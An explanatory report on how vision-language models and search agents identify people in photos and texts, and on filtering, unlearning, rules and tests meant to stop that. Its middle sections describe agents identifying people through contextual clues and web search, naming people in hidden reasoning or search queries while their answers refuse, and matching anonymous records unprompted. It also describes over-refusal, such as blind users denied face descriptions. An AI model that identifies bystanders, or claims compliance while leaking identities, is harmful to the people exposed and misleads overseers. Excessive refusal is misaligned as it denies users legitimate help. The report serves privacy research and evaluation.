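A developer can avoid some of these problems by preventing the model from learning the names in the first place. The simplest way is to remove names from captions and keep the pictures. The model can still learn what faces look like, which it needs for detection, but training does much less to teach it whose they are.

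A name filter works much better for private people than for famous ones. Suppose that it catches 98% of names and that its misses are independent. Someone with one captioned photo has a 2% chance of keeping a name in the data. For someone with 75 captioned photos, the chance that at least one name survives is

$$1-0.98^{75} \approx 0.78$$

A single named caption that the filter misses is sometimes enough for a model to link a name to a face, as Hintersdorf and colleagues found with CLIP. The filter would also miss descriptions such as "the mayor of Harwick". If it removed every name, the model would also lose harmless knowledge, such as who appears in a historical portrait. The developer could keep the names of public figures, but would then need a rule for who counts as one.

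Blurring faces in the training pictures removes more of the information that a model could use to compare people. However, a model trained on few clear faces may become worse at finding them. Weak blurring also did not stop some models trained on DataComp from connecting names to faces. Leaving out all pictures of people would be safer for privacy but would ruin the model for locating and shielding people.

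For a shielding tool, the best compromise is probably to keep clear faces, remove names from their captions, and add training examples with boxes around the faces. Cleaning only the instruction data, as Kim and colleagues did for personal traits, doesn't remove what the image encoder learned earlier. Even with names removed, the model may still learn to compare faces, as FaceNet did from unnamed pictures grouped by person.

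### Costs and public weights

Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help someone who complains about a finished model. Unlearning can be done after training, and a single request may need little computing. Li and colleagues used one photo and six training steps. But the person has to give the company a photo of themselves to be forgotten, and a company that keeps such photos builds up a sensitive list of people who want privacy.

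Removal requests also keep arriving. *MLUBench* (2026), a benchmark for repeated unlearning, found that handling one request after another did severe, cumulative damage to both the model's general performance and the forgetting itself. A company could batch requests to reduce the number of rounds, but people would then have to wait.

A developer that hosts its own model can apply each deletion to the version everyone uses, and can stop customers from fine-tuning on named photos. If the weights are public, anyone who downloaded the model before Jane Doe's request still has a version that can name her. People who download the new version can try to restore her name by retraining it. If a dozen photos are enough to do that, the developer will struggle to show that the model is anonymous under the EDPB's test.

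Filtering names before release holds up better, because there is no old version to recover and an attacker has to supply both the photos and the names. That makes it much harder to name a crowd of strangers, but it does little to protect a woman whose stalker already has two dozen photos of her. Even without the model, the stalker could use ordinary face matching software with just one photo.

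## What still leaks when a model refuses to name someone?

Suppose a user gives an AI agent the protest photo and asks who the woman with the megaphone is. The agent zooms in on a union badge on her jacket, searches for the union's Harwick branch, and opens a page showing the branch officers with their names. It then replies that it can't identify people in images, but that she seems to be the branch secretary. Anyone who reads that reply can find Jane Doe in a minute, even though it doesn't include her name.

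An agent like this can reveal who someone is in three places:

- **The final answer** may state the name.
- **The description** around a withheld name may fit only one person.
- **The trajectory**, meaning everything the agent does before its final answer, may contain the name in its reasoning, its searches or the pages they return.

An agent that leaves the name out of its answer complies at the **answer level**. To comply at the **trajectory level**, it must also avoid working out or looking up who the person is. Refusal rates usually measure only answer-level compliance, and often only part of it, as GPT-4o's revealing descriptions in Kim and colleagues' tests showed.

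### Identifying someone without using their face

The agent in this example didn't need to recognise Jane Doe's face. **Contextual identification** means working out who someone is from other clues, such as clothing, signs, places or companions. Web search makes it much more powerful, because it may turn up a page that explains a clue the model doesn't recognise.

*OpenVLHarness* (2026), which presents a system for agents that work with images, gives an example from Paris Fashion Week. The agent was shown a photo of a woman in a beige jacket and an orange scarf, with her face blurred, and had to say which brand's show she was attending. Without search, the model guessed Miu Miu. With search, it first looked for copies of the photo and found none, then searched for similar images using a description it wrote. The top result was a gallery of street photos from the Hermès show, which also gave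 the season. The agent was not asked to name the woman, but knowing which event someone attended leaves few candidates if only thirty people were there.

The location of a photo can be just as revealing. Aufschläger and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3, with web search and a zoom tool, estimated where photos of people at private homes had been taken. Half of its guesses were within 1.09 km of the correct location.

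Anthropic's published rule against naming people in images doesn't mention contextual clues, and an informal test in 2026 suggests that this gap matters. A user showed Claude Opus 4.6 photos of five public figures and asked who they were. The model named one of them, a YouTuber, after piecing together the event and a companion's T-shirt. Its visible answers about the other four refused throughout, but in two of those cases its displayed reasoning included a name. It had noticed an actor's tattoos in one photo and had used web search to work out which conference a commentator was addressing in the other. The two photos that produced no name anywhere contained very little context.

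Five photos of public figures can't show how often this happens. The test also had no controls. The user didn't try the same photo with and without its clues, told the model a different story each time, and often mentioned what the person did for a living. Any of these could explain the differences.

### How much search adds

To measure such leaks properly, testers need to know who the people really are, which the studies of Anthropic's interviews could not establish for certain. Wen and Li (2026) avoided this problem in *AGENTDOXX* by creating interviews based on people whose identities they already knew. Their study covers only text, but it gives the most detailed account so far of what agents retrieve when they try to identify someone.

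Wen and Li started with r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people say who they are and take questions. A model collected details from web pages that 822 of these people had linked to. GPT-5.4-mini then wrote an invented interview with each person about using AI at work, hinting at identifying details instead of stating them. Reviewers removed all personal names and details such as the titles of the interviewee's own books. Thirty people tried to tell the invented interviews from real ones and were right 49.3% of the time, about the same as guessing.

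Wen and Li then told 15 configurations of AI models, some of which were the same model with different settings, to identify the interviewees. Those with search could run up to ten searches per interview, and the software removed any results from r/IAmA. The five best configurations correctly named 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviewees.

Without search, three open models still named 15% to 28% of the people, using only what they had learned in training. Switching off search therefore removes only part of the risk. To see what search contributed, Wen and Li checked whether each name first appeared in a model's query or in the search results. If the right name appeared in a query first, the model had already guessed it and was using search to check. If it appeared in the results first, the search had probably supplied it.

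Kimi K3, an open model, identified 22.4% of all the interviewees by checking a suspect and 19.1% by discovering the name through search. When Wen and Li removed its access to search, it still identified 81% of the people in the first group but only 25% of those in the second.

When the right person's name appeared in the search results, agents identified them in 91.2% of cases. Finding a page about the person was harder, and even the best configuration did so for only 53.3% of interviews.

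The models' stated confidence was also a fairly good guide to whether they were right. The six strongest configurations were correct 18% to 45% of the time overall, but 89% to 97% of the time when they marked a guess as high-confidence. Somebody trying to expose hundreds of people could therefore keep only the confident answers. Wrong guesses also do harm. When an agent had retrieved the right name but still answered wrongly, it named another specific person 81.6% of the time.

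These rates don't apply to the general public, because everyone in the study had chosen to publish details about themselves. The risk also varied by occupation, and on average the configurations confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's web page usually lists an employer, a research field and publications, which together fit one person, while an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast.

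### When the model withholds the name

Wen and Li tested several protections on 143 of the interviews. They chose interviews of varying difficulty that at least one of 12 configurations had already solved. Average accuracy on this sample was 75.1% before any protection, far higher than on the full set.

Masking names of places, organisations and the like with a standard tool reduced average accuracy only to 62.0%, and 85.3% of the people were still identified by at least one configuration. That combined figure may be too low, because Kimi K3 alone also scored 85.3%, and the two can match only if no other configuration identified anyone Kimi K3 missed. People were often identifiable from ordinary phrases, such as a job combined with a project and a number of years.

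Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, lowering average accuracy to 34.2%. But several reasoning models detected the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and still named the right person.

The most effective protection was an instruction telling the models not to identify anyone or work out who they were. Average accuracy fell to 21.6%. The trajectories show that this figure overstates the protection:

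| Configuration | Replies that named someone | Name withheld, but person described | Name withheld after search had found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (highest reasoning setting) | 0 of 143 | 6% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 143 | 99% | 63% |
| Kimi K3 | 10 of 143 | 55% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 72 of 143 | 25% | 37% |
| All 12 configurations | 727 of 1,716 | 58% | 37% |

The last two columns are shares of the replies that withheld the name. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0% for accuracy, so they would appear equally safe on a test that counted only correct names. But Gemini described the person in nearly every reply that withheld a name, while Terra usually returned nothing.

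Replies that withheld a name could still describe the person very specifically. One gave the person's academic field, an unusual job title and the names of two institutions. A reader could probably find the person's name by searching for these details.

The instruction changed how the agents searched. The person's name appeared in the search results in 76.6% of runs without the instruction and 43.8% of runs with it. That is still twice the rate at which the agents gave the right name in their answers.

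The instruction had little effect on some models. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, named someone in 139 of 143 replies. Across all configurations, about half of the replies that still named someone identified the wrong person.

### Why a hidden name still matters

When an agent searches for a person's name, it sends that name to whoever runs the search engine, even if it never tells the user. In one of Wen and Li's examples, an agent ran eight searches, two of which included the person's real name, and received eight pages that named the person. It then returned an empty answer. Although the user learned nothing, the search company could have logged a link between the interview's details and the name.

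Private information may also appear in a model's reasoning, which some products display. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gave models invented personal records and told them not to disclose other people's data. Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of replies revealed protected data only in the reasoning. Telling the models to keep it out of their reasoning as well made no significant difference. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) also found that models used private data freely in their reasoning, despite instructions to be discreet.

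A detail in a model's reasoning can appear in a later reply, because some systems keep earlier reasoning in the conversation, where the model can read it. Otroshi Shahreza removed a person's record after the first reply, left the reasoning in place, and asked what the model had found. One small model repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 such conversations.

Even a refusal can reveal information. When Otroshi Shahreza asked Qwen3 32B whether people had a mental-health diagnosis, the model refused for 75% of those who had one and 25% of those who didn't. It had checked the record before deciding whether to refuse. A model that refused only when it recognised a face would leak information in the same way.

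### Identifying people when nobody asked

A model trained to refuse "who is this?" may still identify someone when the user hasn't asked for a name. Suppose a charity has a file of anonymous complaints about how police handled the march, and a list of its volunteers with their roles and shifts. The charity asks an agent whether medics had more trouble than other volunteers. While comparing the two files, the agent might remark that complaint 14 must have come from Jane Doe.

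In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested for this with pairs of ten-record tables, one anonymous and one with identified people. Exactly one person appeared in both. The tables shared five kinds of detail, three broad and two distinctive. For each pair, a user made one of three requests: an ordinary analysis, a search for anyone who appeared in both tables, or a search for one particular person.

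In one ordinary analysis, the user asked whether customers who wrote more reviews also spent more. On requests like this, Claude 4.5 matched the anonymous record to the right person in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the kind of detail the tables shared. GPT-5 did so in 0% to 25%. Neither model refused. When the user asked for anyone who appeared in both tables, GPT-5's rate rose to between 80% and 90%, so a lack of ability doesn't explain its lower match rate in ordinary work.

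The test probably encourages matching more than most office work would. Ko and colleagues designed every task to require both tables, and each table has only ten records, so a single overlap is easy to spot. The result is better evidence that agents identify people unprompted than of how often they do.

An instruction not to match records between the tables reduced Claude's average rate in ordinary analysis from 77% to 7%. Its usefulness score, which measures whether it completed the task, fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. When the user asked Claude to identify a particular person, the same instruction reduced the score from 0.99 to 0.45. Ko and colleagues call this over-refusal, but some of the drop may be the instruction working as intended, since the task was to identify someone.

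Larger collections of details give an agent more clues. Ko and colleagues also used 40 of the search histories that AOL released without users' names in 2006, choosing ones with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. A Gemini agent with web search identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public records.

### Linking details across pictures

Photo collections carry the same risk. One picture might show a face and a front door, another the same door and a street sign, and a third a parcel with a name on it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *MultiPriv* whether VLMs could connect such details. They invented 40 people and made ten images and a written profile for each. The models had to, for example, decide whether two pictures belonged to the same person, or follow clues from a face to a place to an identity.

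Many models did well on the linking tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.83 out of 1, and the best version of Qwen3-VL, an open model, scored 0.87. GPT-5 scored only 0.46, mostly because it refused 45% of the questions. It was right on 91% of those it answered. Its refusal rate rose from 30% at low reasoning effort to 68% at high effort. At medium effort, it refused 43% of questions in English and 56% in Chinese.

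*MultiPriv* also tested how well the models could draw boxes around private details such as faces and number plates. It counts accurate boxes as a privacy risk, although a blurring tool needs the same skill. No model's boxes had an average overlap with the correct ones above 0.52, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.44. The box and identification scores measure different things, but they suggest that a model can be good at working out whose pictures it has and poor at locating the details that should be blurred.

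Sun and colleagues used invented people and planted the connections between their pictures, so real albums may be harder to link. Newer models have also replaced most of the ones they tested.

### Wider rules and limits on searching

A rule against recognising faces would not have stopped the agent that found Jane Doe through her union badge. A better rule would forbid working out who a private person is from any clue, including clothes, tattoos, companions and places.

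Users have good reasons to ask about all of these details. A blind user may want to know what someone is wearing, and a journalist may want to know what a banner says. One workable rule is to let the model describe what is visible but not add facts that narrow down who the person is. It could mention a red jacket with a union badge, but not that the wearer is the Harwick branch secretary. This rule would have prevented many of the descriptions that Wen and Li found alongside withheld names, but it wouldn't stop a user from searching for the badge.

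The user who ran the five-photo test proposed blocking searches for a person's identity unless the picture clearly comes from a public event or public media. That exception would suit a commentator on a conference stage. But a protest is also a public event, so the exception would expose protesters, who most need protection.

Software outside the model can check searches before they run. A photo service could block any image search on a crop that contains a person, or stop an agent from searching for a name the user had not supplied. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) does a similar check in testing, recording what an agent sends to each tool and comparing it with what the tool needs.

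Wen and Li's data give a rough idea of how well the name check might work. Kimi K3 searched for the person by name in about 87% of the cases it got right, so the check would often have caught those identifications. But GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick almost never searched by name, so the check would have missed nearly all of their correct identifications. By the time an agent searches for a name, it has also already guessed who the person is, so the software would need to keep that guess out of the answer as well as block the search.

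### Hiding the reasoning

Developers can also keep the reasoning away from users. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, explains that no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. A separate model writes a summary, which recent Claude models leave out unless the developer asks for it, while Opus 4.6 returns it by default. The summary keeps the main ideas of the reasoning, so it can still leak a person's name if the name is one of them.

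Hiding the reasoning protects the person in the photo from the user, but it doesn't stop the agent from identifying them or searching for them. It also removes the evidence that something went wrong. If the five-photo test had shown only final answers, it would have recorded four refusals and one failure, and nobody would have known that the reasoning behind the refusals contained two names.

Auditors who check only a system's final output can miss private data that leaked inside the system. *AgentLeak* (2026) examined 4,979 runs of multi-agent systems and found that in 41.7% of them, the final output passed every privacy check despite an internal leak. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) argues that, where they have access, auditors should examine what a system retrieves and which tools receive it.

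Removing private details from the reasoning before displaying it would preserve some of the evidence. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared several filters that do this and found that none was best for every model. The filters were also tested on details already in the user's request, which are easier to catch than a name the agent has inferred.

A developer could instead hide the trajectory from users and let approved auditors see it. The stored records would contain the names of people who had never used the service, so the developer would have to protect those records and eventually delete them. In tests where the identities are known, a program could check each trajectory for the right name and store only whether it appeared.

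### Using attacks to decide what to hide

The measures described so far depend on the agent's developer. An author or publisher can also remove identifying clues from a text before any agent reads it, using the record of an attack to find which clues to remove. For example, if an agent identified someone after searching for an unusual job title, the author or publisher should remove that title.

Wen and Li turned this idea into a tool:

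1. They gave GPT-5.4-mini each interview, the details it was based on, the agents' searches and results, and the reasoning of the three open models that reveal it.
2. GPT-5.4-mini picked out the exact phrases that had helped to identify the person, often because of how they combined.
3. Wen and Li used these choices to train a much smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to find such phrases in new interviews, without any attack records.

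Training made the small model more selective. Before training, it marked 8.2% of the text as risky, and only a fifth of that matched GPT-5.4-mini's choices. Afterwards, it marked 2.7%, and 77% of that matched, but it still missed about half of what GPT-5.4-mini had chosen.

Deleting the marked phrases reduced the attackers' average accuracy from 75.1% to 35.1%, compared with 62.0% for standard masking, but it removed about six times as much text as masking. Rewording them instead left accuracy at 48.4%, slightly worse than the 45.9% Wen and Li got by masking names and then paraphrasing, though it changed less of the text. After the deletions, the strongest attackers still identified more than half of the people. Wen and Li didn't measure how useful the edited interviews remained.

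The same approach could work for photos. A record of the search for Jane Doe would show that the agent had zoomed in on her badge, so a shielding tool would learn to cover badges as well as faces. But someone would first have to run the attack with a model that doesn't refuse.

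## Can a model tell a protective request from an identifying one?

A developer can give a model one of two broad policies on naming people. Under a **blanket rule**, the model never names anyone in a picture. Under a **conditional rule**, its answer depends on who is asking, who is in the picture and why the user wants the name. A blanket rule is easier to train and test, but the model will refuse people who have good reasons for asking. A conditional rule could help those people, provided the model can distinguish them from everyone else who asks.

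A model often can't tell from the wording of a request whether it is meant to protect someone. For example, it might receive the same photo of a woman from two people, each with the message "Who is this woman? I need to reach her family." One sender is a relief worker who has found her unconscious after a flood, and the other is a man she moved house to escape.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave an influential account of what separates such cases in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). In her theory of **contextual integrity**, privacy means that information flows in ways that fit the norms of its setting. For example, a doctor may share what a patient says with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer. Sharing information can therefore violate privacy even if the information was never secret. Hundreds of people at a protest could see Jane Doe's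 face, but that doesn't make it appropriate to send her boss a list of who was there.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *MPCI-Bench*, use the theory's five standard parameters to describe a flow: its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and **transmission principle**, meaning the terms on which the information passes. The two requests compare like this:

| Parameter | Relief worker's request | Stalker's request |
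|---|---|---|
| Sender | The AI service | The AI service |
| Subject | Jane Doe | Jane Doe |
| Type of information | Her name | Her name |
| Recipient | A relief agency | A man she is avoiding |
| Terms | In confidence, only to reach her family | No limits, and against her wishes |

The flows differ only in the last two rows, and the model has only the user's claims about those. Contextual integrity can therefore explain which answer would be right in each case, but it doesn't help the model work out which case it is in. The legal principle of purpose limitation has the same problem when a user's purpose differs from the developer's.

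### What a broad rule cost blind users

Be My Eyes runs an app for people who are blind or have low vision. In 2023 it began testing Be My AI, which used GPT-4V to describe users' photos. According to OpenAI, the test grew from nearly 200 people to 16,000 by September, when users were asking for about 25,000 descriptions a day. Many wanted to know what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves.

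The model often wouldn't describe faces to people using the Be My Eyes app. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) explains that OpenAI's system might blur faces or leave them out of descriptions for privacy reasons, and that the app might refuse some photos altogether. Users complained, and Be My Eyes agreed that the missing descriptions made it hard for them to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. The company said it was asking only for description, because identification raised legal issues that would take longer to resolve. A week later, OpenAI wrote that it was designing safeguards that would let the app describe faces without naming anyone.

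This is a strong argument against broad refusals but a weaker one against a blanket rule on names. The rule that caused the problem also covered description, and OpenAI could narrow it without judging anyone's motives.

A blind person using an app that never names anyone still can't recognise a colleague across a room the way a sighted person can. OpenAI hoped to find a way "someday" for blind users to identify people as sighted people do. But sighted people mostly recognise people they already know, so matching that ability would require a list of the user's acquaintances, not a model that can name strangers.

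### Why a good reason is not enough

The main argument for a blanket rule is that a model can't check what users say about themselves. Its mistakes can also harm people outside the conversation. If the model refuses a relief worker, the worker will notice and can complain or try another way, but a woman may never learn that a model gave her name to the man she was avoiding. A developer will therefore hear far more about refusals than about wrongful identifications, and may loosen the rule too much.

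A rough calculation shows how sure the model would need to be. Let *p* be the probability that the user's story is true, *B* the benefit of naming Jane Doe to a real relief worker, and *H* the harm of naming her to a stalker. Naming her does more good than harm on average only if

$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

If the harm is 50 times the benefit, *p* must be above 50/51, or about 98%. If 90% of the people who send this message are honest, *p* is too low. A more detailed story won't raise it much, because a stalker can write one too, or have a model write it.

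Now suppose the service checks credentials, and that 95% of real relief workers pass the check but only 1% of impostors do. Before the check, the odds that a user is honest are 9 to 1. For a user who passes, they become

$$9 \times \frac{0.95}{0.01} = 855 \text{ to } 1$$

which is about 99.9%. These numbers are invented, but the general point holds. Only evidence that a liar would struggle to produce can justify a different answer, and it usually has to come from outside the conversation.

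Some requests need no such evidence. If a stalker asks for every face in a photo to be blurred, he learns nothing about who anyone is, so the model can comply without knowing why he wants it. "Blur Jane Doe" is different because the blurred patch shows which woman she is. A model can therefore sort many requests by what the answer would reveal to the worst person likely to ask. That is much easier to judge than a motive, and rules based on it are probably the most reliable kind of conditional rule.

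### How well models handle conditions

The simplest condition is one that the user states. *Specify Privacy Yourself* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 VLMs on questions about images, with instructions on what to keep private. The best model complied only about 24% of the time, but training for the task raised compliance to 96.88%. Models can evidently learn to follow a stated privacy rule, but this is still far from deciding whether a stranger is telling the truth.

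MPCI-Bench requires more judgement. Wang and Zhang started with photos containing private information and had GPT-4o invent two situations for each, one in which sharing the photo would be appropriate and one in which it wouldn't. In one example, a photographer has a photo of someone in traditional dress at a festival. Sending it to a cultural archivist is fine, but sending it to an employer screening the person for a job is not. GPT-4o then expanded the situations into short stories in which the photo would help with a task. After filtering, 1,026 pairs remained.

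The researchers first asked models whether sharing would be appropriate, and GPT-5 was right about 93.7% of the stories. They then had the models act as office assistants with access to email and other tools, and recorded what they sent:

| Model and instructions | Leaked the picture or its private content when sharing was wrong | Shared the picture when sharing was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56.9% | 92.0% |
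| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 98.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.1% | 97.3% |
| Mistral Large 3, told to reason first | 8.6% | 13.4% |
| Mistral Large 3, told to check privacy norms first | 29.6% | 92.0% |

GPT-5 leaked far more than it judged appropriate. When the researchers showed it the assistant's work so far and asked about the next step, its scores imply that it approved only about 16% of the inappropriate cases. A developer who only asks a model to judge requests will therefore overestimate how well it behaves.

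Telling Mistral to reason first mostly made it refuse everything. Telling it to check the privacy norms of the situation worked much better, which suggests that the model had learned the norms but didn't apply them unless prompted.

All these results probably overstate how well a model would handle Jane Doe's case, because the stories gave the models accurate information about who would receive the picture. In addition, GPT-4o both wrote the stories and judged the outcomes. The assistants were also sharing pictures, and nobody asked them to name the people shown.

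Models do no better in simulated physical settings. *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* tested 12 models with sound and video from a simulator. When the social context changed, no model chose correctly more than 65% of the time. When commands conflicted, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed the task and preserved privacy in only 51% of cases.

A model may also respond to irrelevant facts about the person asking. In *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4V whether the person in each of 630 images was female or male. They repeated the question under 20 identities, telling the model, for example, "I identify as Asian, and I am a woman." The model refused 56.0% of the time when the user identified as a white transgender person and 40.4% when the user identified as Black and non-binary. Refusals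 were much less common when the user identified as a man or a woman of the same race. The published version, *Refusal as Silence* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), reports the same pattern.

GPT-4V is an old model, and classifying gender is not identification. But when the researchers asked it to explain its classifications and it refused, it usually said it couldn't discuss "the identity or personal details of real people", so it may have applied a rule meant for identification to a different task. The study also suggests a risk with conditional rules in general, since a model trained to consider who is asking may learn to use whatever the user discloses, including facts that should make no difference.

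Refusals can also depend on who is in the picture. According to *VISTA* (2026), Qwen2-VL refused to describe 50.8% of Asian people but 35.4% of Black people, and Phi-3.5-Vision showed a similar gap. The other four models rarely refused anyone.

### Public figures and private people

One compromise is to let a model name only public figures. It could then caption a photo of a senator at a lectern or tell a blind reader who is pictured on a newspaper's front page. Senators also have less reason than most people to expect anonymity.

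It is hard to decide who counts as a public figure. A town councillor, the organiser of the protest and a woman whose restaurant review went viral last week could each be classed as public or private. Software could enforce a decision by releasing a name only if it appears on an approved list. But a private person may share a name with someone on the list, or look enough like a senator that the model wrongly places the senator at a protest.

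Being famous also settles only one of the five parameters, the subject. Naming a senator at a lectern reveals nothing new, but if the photo shows her in a clinic's waiting room, her name reveals something about her health. A better rule would let the model name public figures only when the picture shows them in their public role. The model could often judge this from the scene, without relying on the user's story, although a user could get round the rule by cropping out the waiting room.

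### Protective jobs that need recognition

A blanket ban on matching faces as well as naming people would make some kinds of protection impossible. The least revealing example is a request to "blur everyone except me". The program has to compare faces, but it can reveal at most where one person stood in one photo. Requiring a live selfie instead of an uploaded picture would make it harder for users to pass off someone else's face as their own.

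*MMPB* (2025), a benchmark for personalised assistants, already tests VLMs on the skill this requires. It provides five reference images of each person, animal or object that a model has to recognise. The same skill would let a user find anyone else, so the safeguard has to control whose photos the assistant accepts.

Finding misuse of one's own likeness requires a much larger search. If Jane Doe suspects that somebody is using her face in fake profiles or intimate images, a service has to compare her face with those in pictures from all over the web. If its matcher wrongly accepts one stranger in a million, a search of a billion faces would return about 1,000 pictures of other people, and some might be intimate. The service would also need a database with an embedding of every face it had collected. A stalker could use that database to find Jane Doe, and building it by untargeted scraping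 is illegal in the EU.

A relief agency tracing missing people can use a far smaller gallery, because it needs to compare the people it finds only with those reported missing. A search for an ordinary protester would then normally return nothing. But a stalker can report a woman missing. The agency can guard against this by first telling her that someone is looking for her, and passing on her details only if she agrees. Nobody then has to judge whether the person who reported her missing was honest. In terms of contextual integrity, this changes who receives the information and on what terms.

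### Consent, phones and approved users

Developers have three main ways to allow some recognition without offering it to everyone. The first is a gallery of people who have consented, which would suit a blind user who wants to know which friends are in the room. However, the system has to scan strangers' faces to find the friends, so the EDPB would require the strangers' consent too. Consent for one purpose also may not extend to another. For example, someone might let a friend's app find her in wedding photos but not in protest photos.

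Niu, Zhang and colleagues studied photos that people share without the consent of others in them, and found that existing protection methods can't reliably predict individuals' privacy preferences. People may also consent under pressure, for example if an employer makes enrolment a condition of the job.

The second option is to keep the gallery and the matching on the user's phone. The company then never receives the faces, which reduces the damage from a data breach and makes it harder for the company to reuse them. But Jane Doe needs protection from the user, which this option doesn't provide. A stalker with one photo of her could add it to his phone's gallery without anyone else knowing.

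The third is to give access only to approved bodies, such as relief agencies, after checking their credentials. The service can log every search and suspend an organisation that misuses it. This offers the strongest evidence about who is asking, but it doesn't prove why an employee ran a particular search. An insider might look up a former partner, or somebody might steal an account. Small volunteer groups, which often arrive first after a flood, may not qualify. If the approved body is the police, it may be the danger that protesters need protection from.

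These arrangements work better together. A missing-persons service could restrict access to approved agencies, search only for people reported missing, and require a second staff member to approve each search. For a blind user's phone, the safest gallery is probably one that friends join from their own phones and can leave at any time. This makes it much harder to add someone secretly, though the phone still has to scan strangers' faces.

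### How a device can gain a second use

All these limits depend on the company keeping them in place, and Meta's smart glasses show how quickly that could change. People buy the glasses to take photos, make calls and talk to an AI assistant. In early 2026 Meta was considering adding face recognition to them, about five years after removing the technology from Facebook, according to The Independent's *Meta plans to roll out controversial software to its glasses*. The feature, called Name Tag, would tell wearers who was in front of them.

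Pixel Envy's *Meta Plans to Add Facial Recognition to Its Smart Glasses* quotes a New York Times report on an internal document from May 2025. The document described a plan to offer the feature to attendees of a conference for the blind before the general public, but the conference release didn't happen. The document also suggested launching in a "dynamic political environment". Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* explains that Meta expected privacy advocates to be busy with other issues then.

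The Be My Eyes case shows that blind users have a real need for this ability, but releasing it to everyone would also have given it to people without that need.

On 4 June 2026, WIRED reported that Meta had already put code for the face-recognition feature in its Meta AI app, which connects the glasses to a phone. *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) dates the core parts to as early as January. At the time, Meta was publicly saying it was still "thinking through" face recognition, according to WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*.

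Dellinger (2026) notes in *Meta Removes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses, Is Mad About it* that people had downloaded the app to more than 50 million devices. The face-recognition feature was never active, and Meta removed the code the day after the report. A Meta spokesman called the reporting dishonest for not making clear sooner that the feature was switched off, and told WIRED that the company had made "no final decision".

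PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026) describes a system that would identify people through on-device matching, using biometric data stored on the user's phone. It also mentions earlier reports that the glasses might identify anyone with a public account on services such as Instagram, and says that more than 70 advocacy organisations had urged Meta to drop its plans. Moving from a wearer's friends to anyone with a public account would mostly mean changing the set of faces the system matches against. Meta could do that with a software update to glasses people already own, and a passer-by could not tell which version a wearer was using.

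The dispute has continued since Meta removed the code. In September 2026, two parents and their children in Illinois and California sued Meta over the unreleased software, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. The News International's *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (2026) describes a proposed class action alleging that Meta took millions of photos from Facebook and Instagram without consent to develop AI for the glasses.

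In late October, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey opened an inquiry into Meta's AI glasses. Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks* reports that the inquiry concerns allegations that the glasses capture sensitive images of users and bystanders without consent, and that Meta trains AI models on those images. Mangalam (2026) reports in *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* that the senators gave Meta until 25 November to reply.

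## How would one test that a model protects people and does not identify them?

Suppose a company claims that its model can find everyone in a photograph but will not name any of them. To check this, a tester needs photos of people the tester can already name, with every face marked, and a record of everything the model does with each photo. The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as success.

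### The same photos for both kinds of request

The tester makes four requests about every photo, each in a new conversation so that one answer can't influence another. The tester asks the model to protect people ("put a box around every face"), to identify someone ("who is the man on the left?"), to describe the photo in general terms, and to do something harmless, such as read a banner.

All four requests should use the same photos, because attaching an image can change how often a model refuses, whatever the request. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares responses to 1,319 harmless requests with and without an image. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, refused 40.0% of them without an image and 74.1% with a blank one. If a tester attached photos to the identifying requests but not the harmless ones, the model's refusals might look like protection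 of people's identities when they were partly caused by the presence of an image.

Scoring each reply as "refused" or "answered" is too crude. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of over-refusal, distinguishes direct answers, refusals and "safe completions", which are useful without doing harm. For the protest photo, a safe completion might describe a woman with a megaphone without naming her.

### Four numbers to report together

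1. **Protective success** is the share of faces that the model's boxes cover. The tester should also report how many photos had every face covered, and how much else the boxes covered, since a single box around the whole picture would cover everyone.
2. **Over-refusal** is the share of protective and harmless requests that the model declines.
3. **Identification** is the share of identifying requests to which the model answers with the right name, counting only people it is able to recognise. Wrong names need a separate count.
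4. **Leakage** is the share of runs in which the person's identity gets out in some other way, through a revealing description or somewhere in the trajectory.

A tester can check whether a description identifies someone by giving it to another person with a search engine and seeing whether they find the name. If the product also blurs faces, the tester should run a face matcher on the blurred faces, as Aufschläger and colleagues did with pedestrians.

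These invented results show why one number isn't enough:

| Model | Faces covered | Protective requests refused | Known people named | Identity leaked in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 97% | 0% | 88% | 91% |
| C | 96% | 2% | 1% | 64% |
| D | 61% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| E | 95% | 3% | 2% | 4% |

Model A protects nobody, despite its perfect scores for identification and leakage. Model B is the best at finding faces but also names nearly everyone it can recognize. Models C and D look as good as E, except that C does worse in the last column and D finds fewer faces. E is the only model a protester should use, although it doesn't come first in any column.

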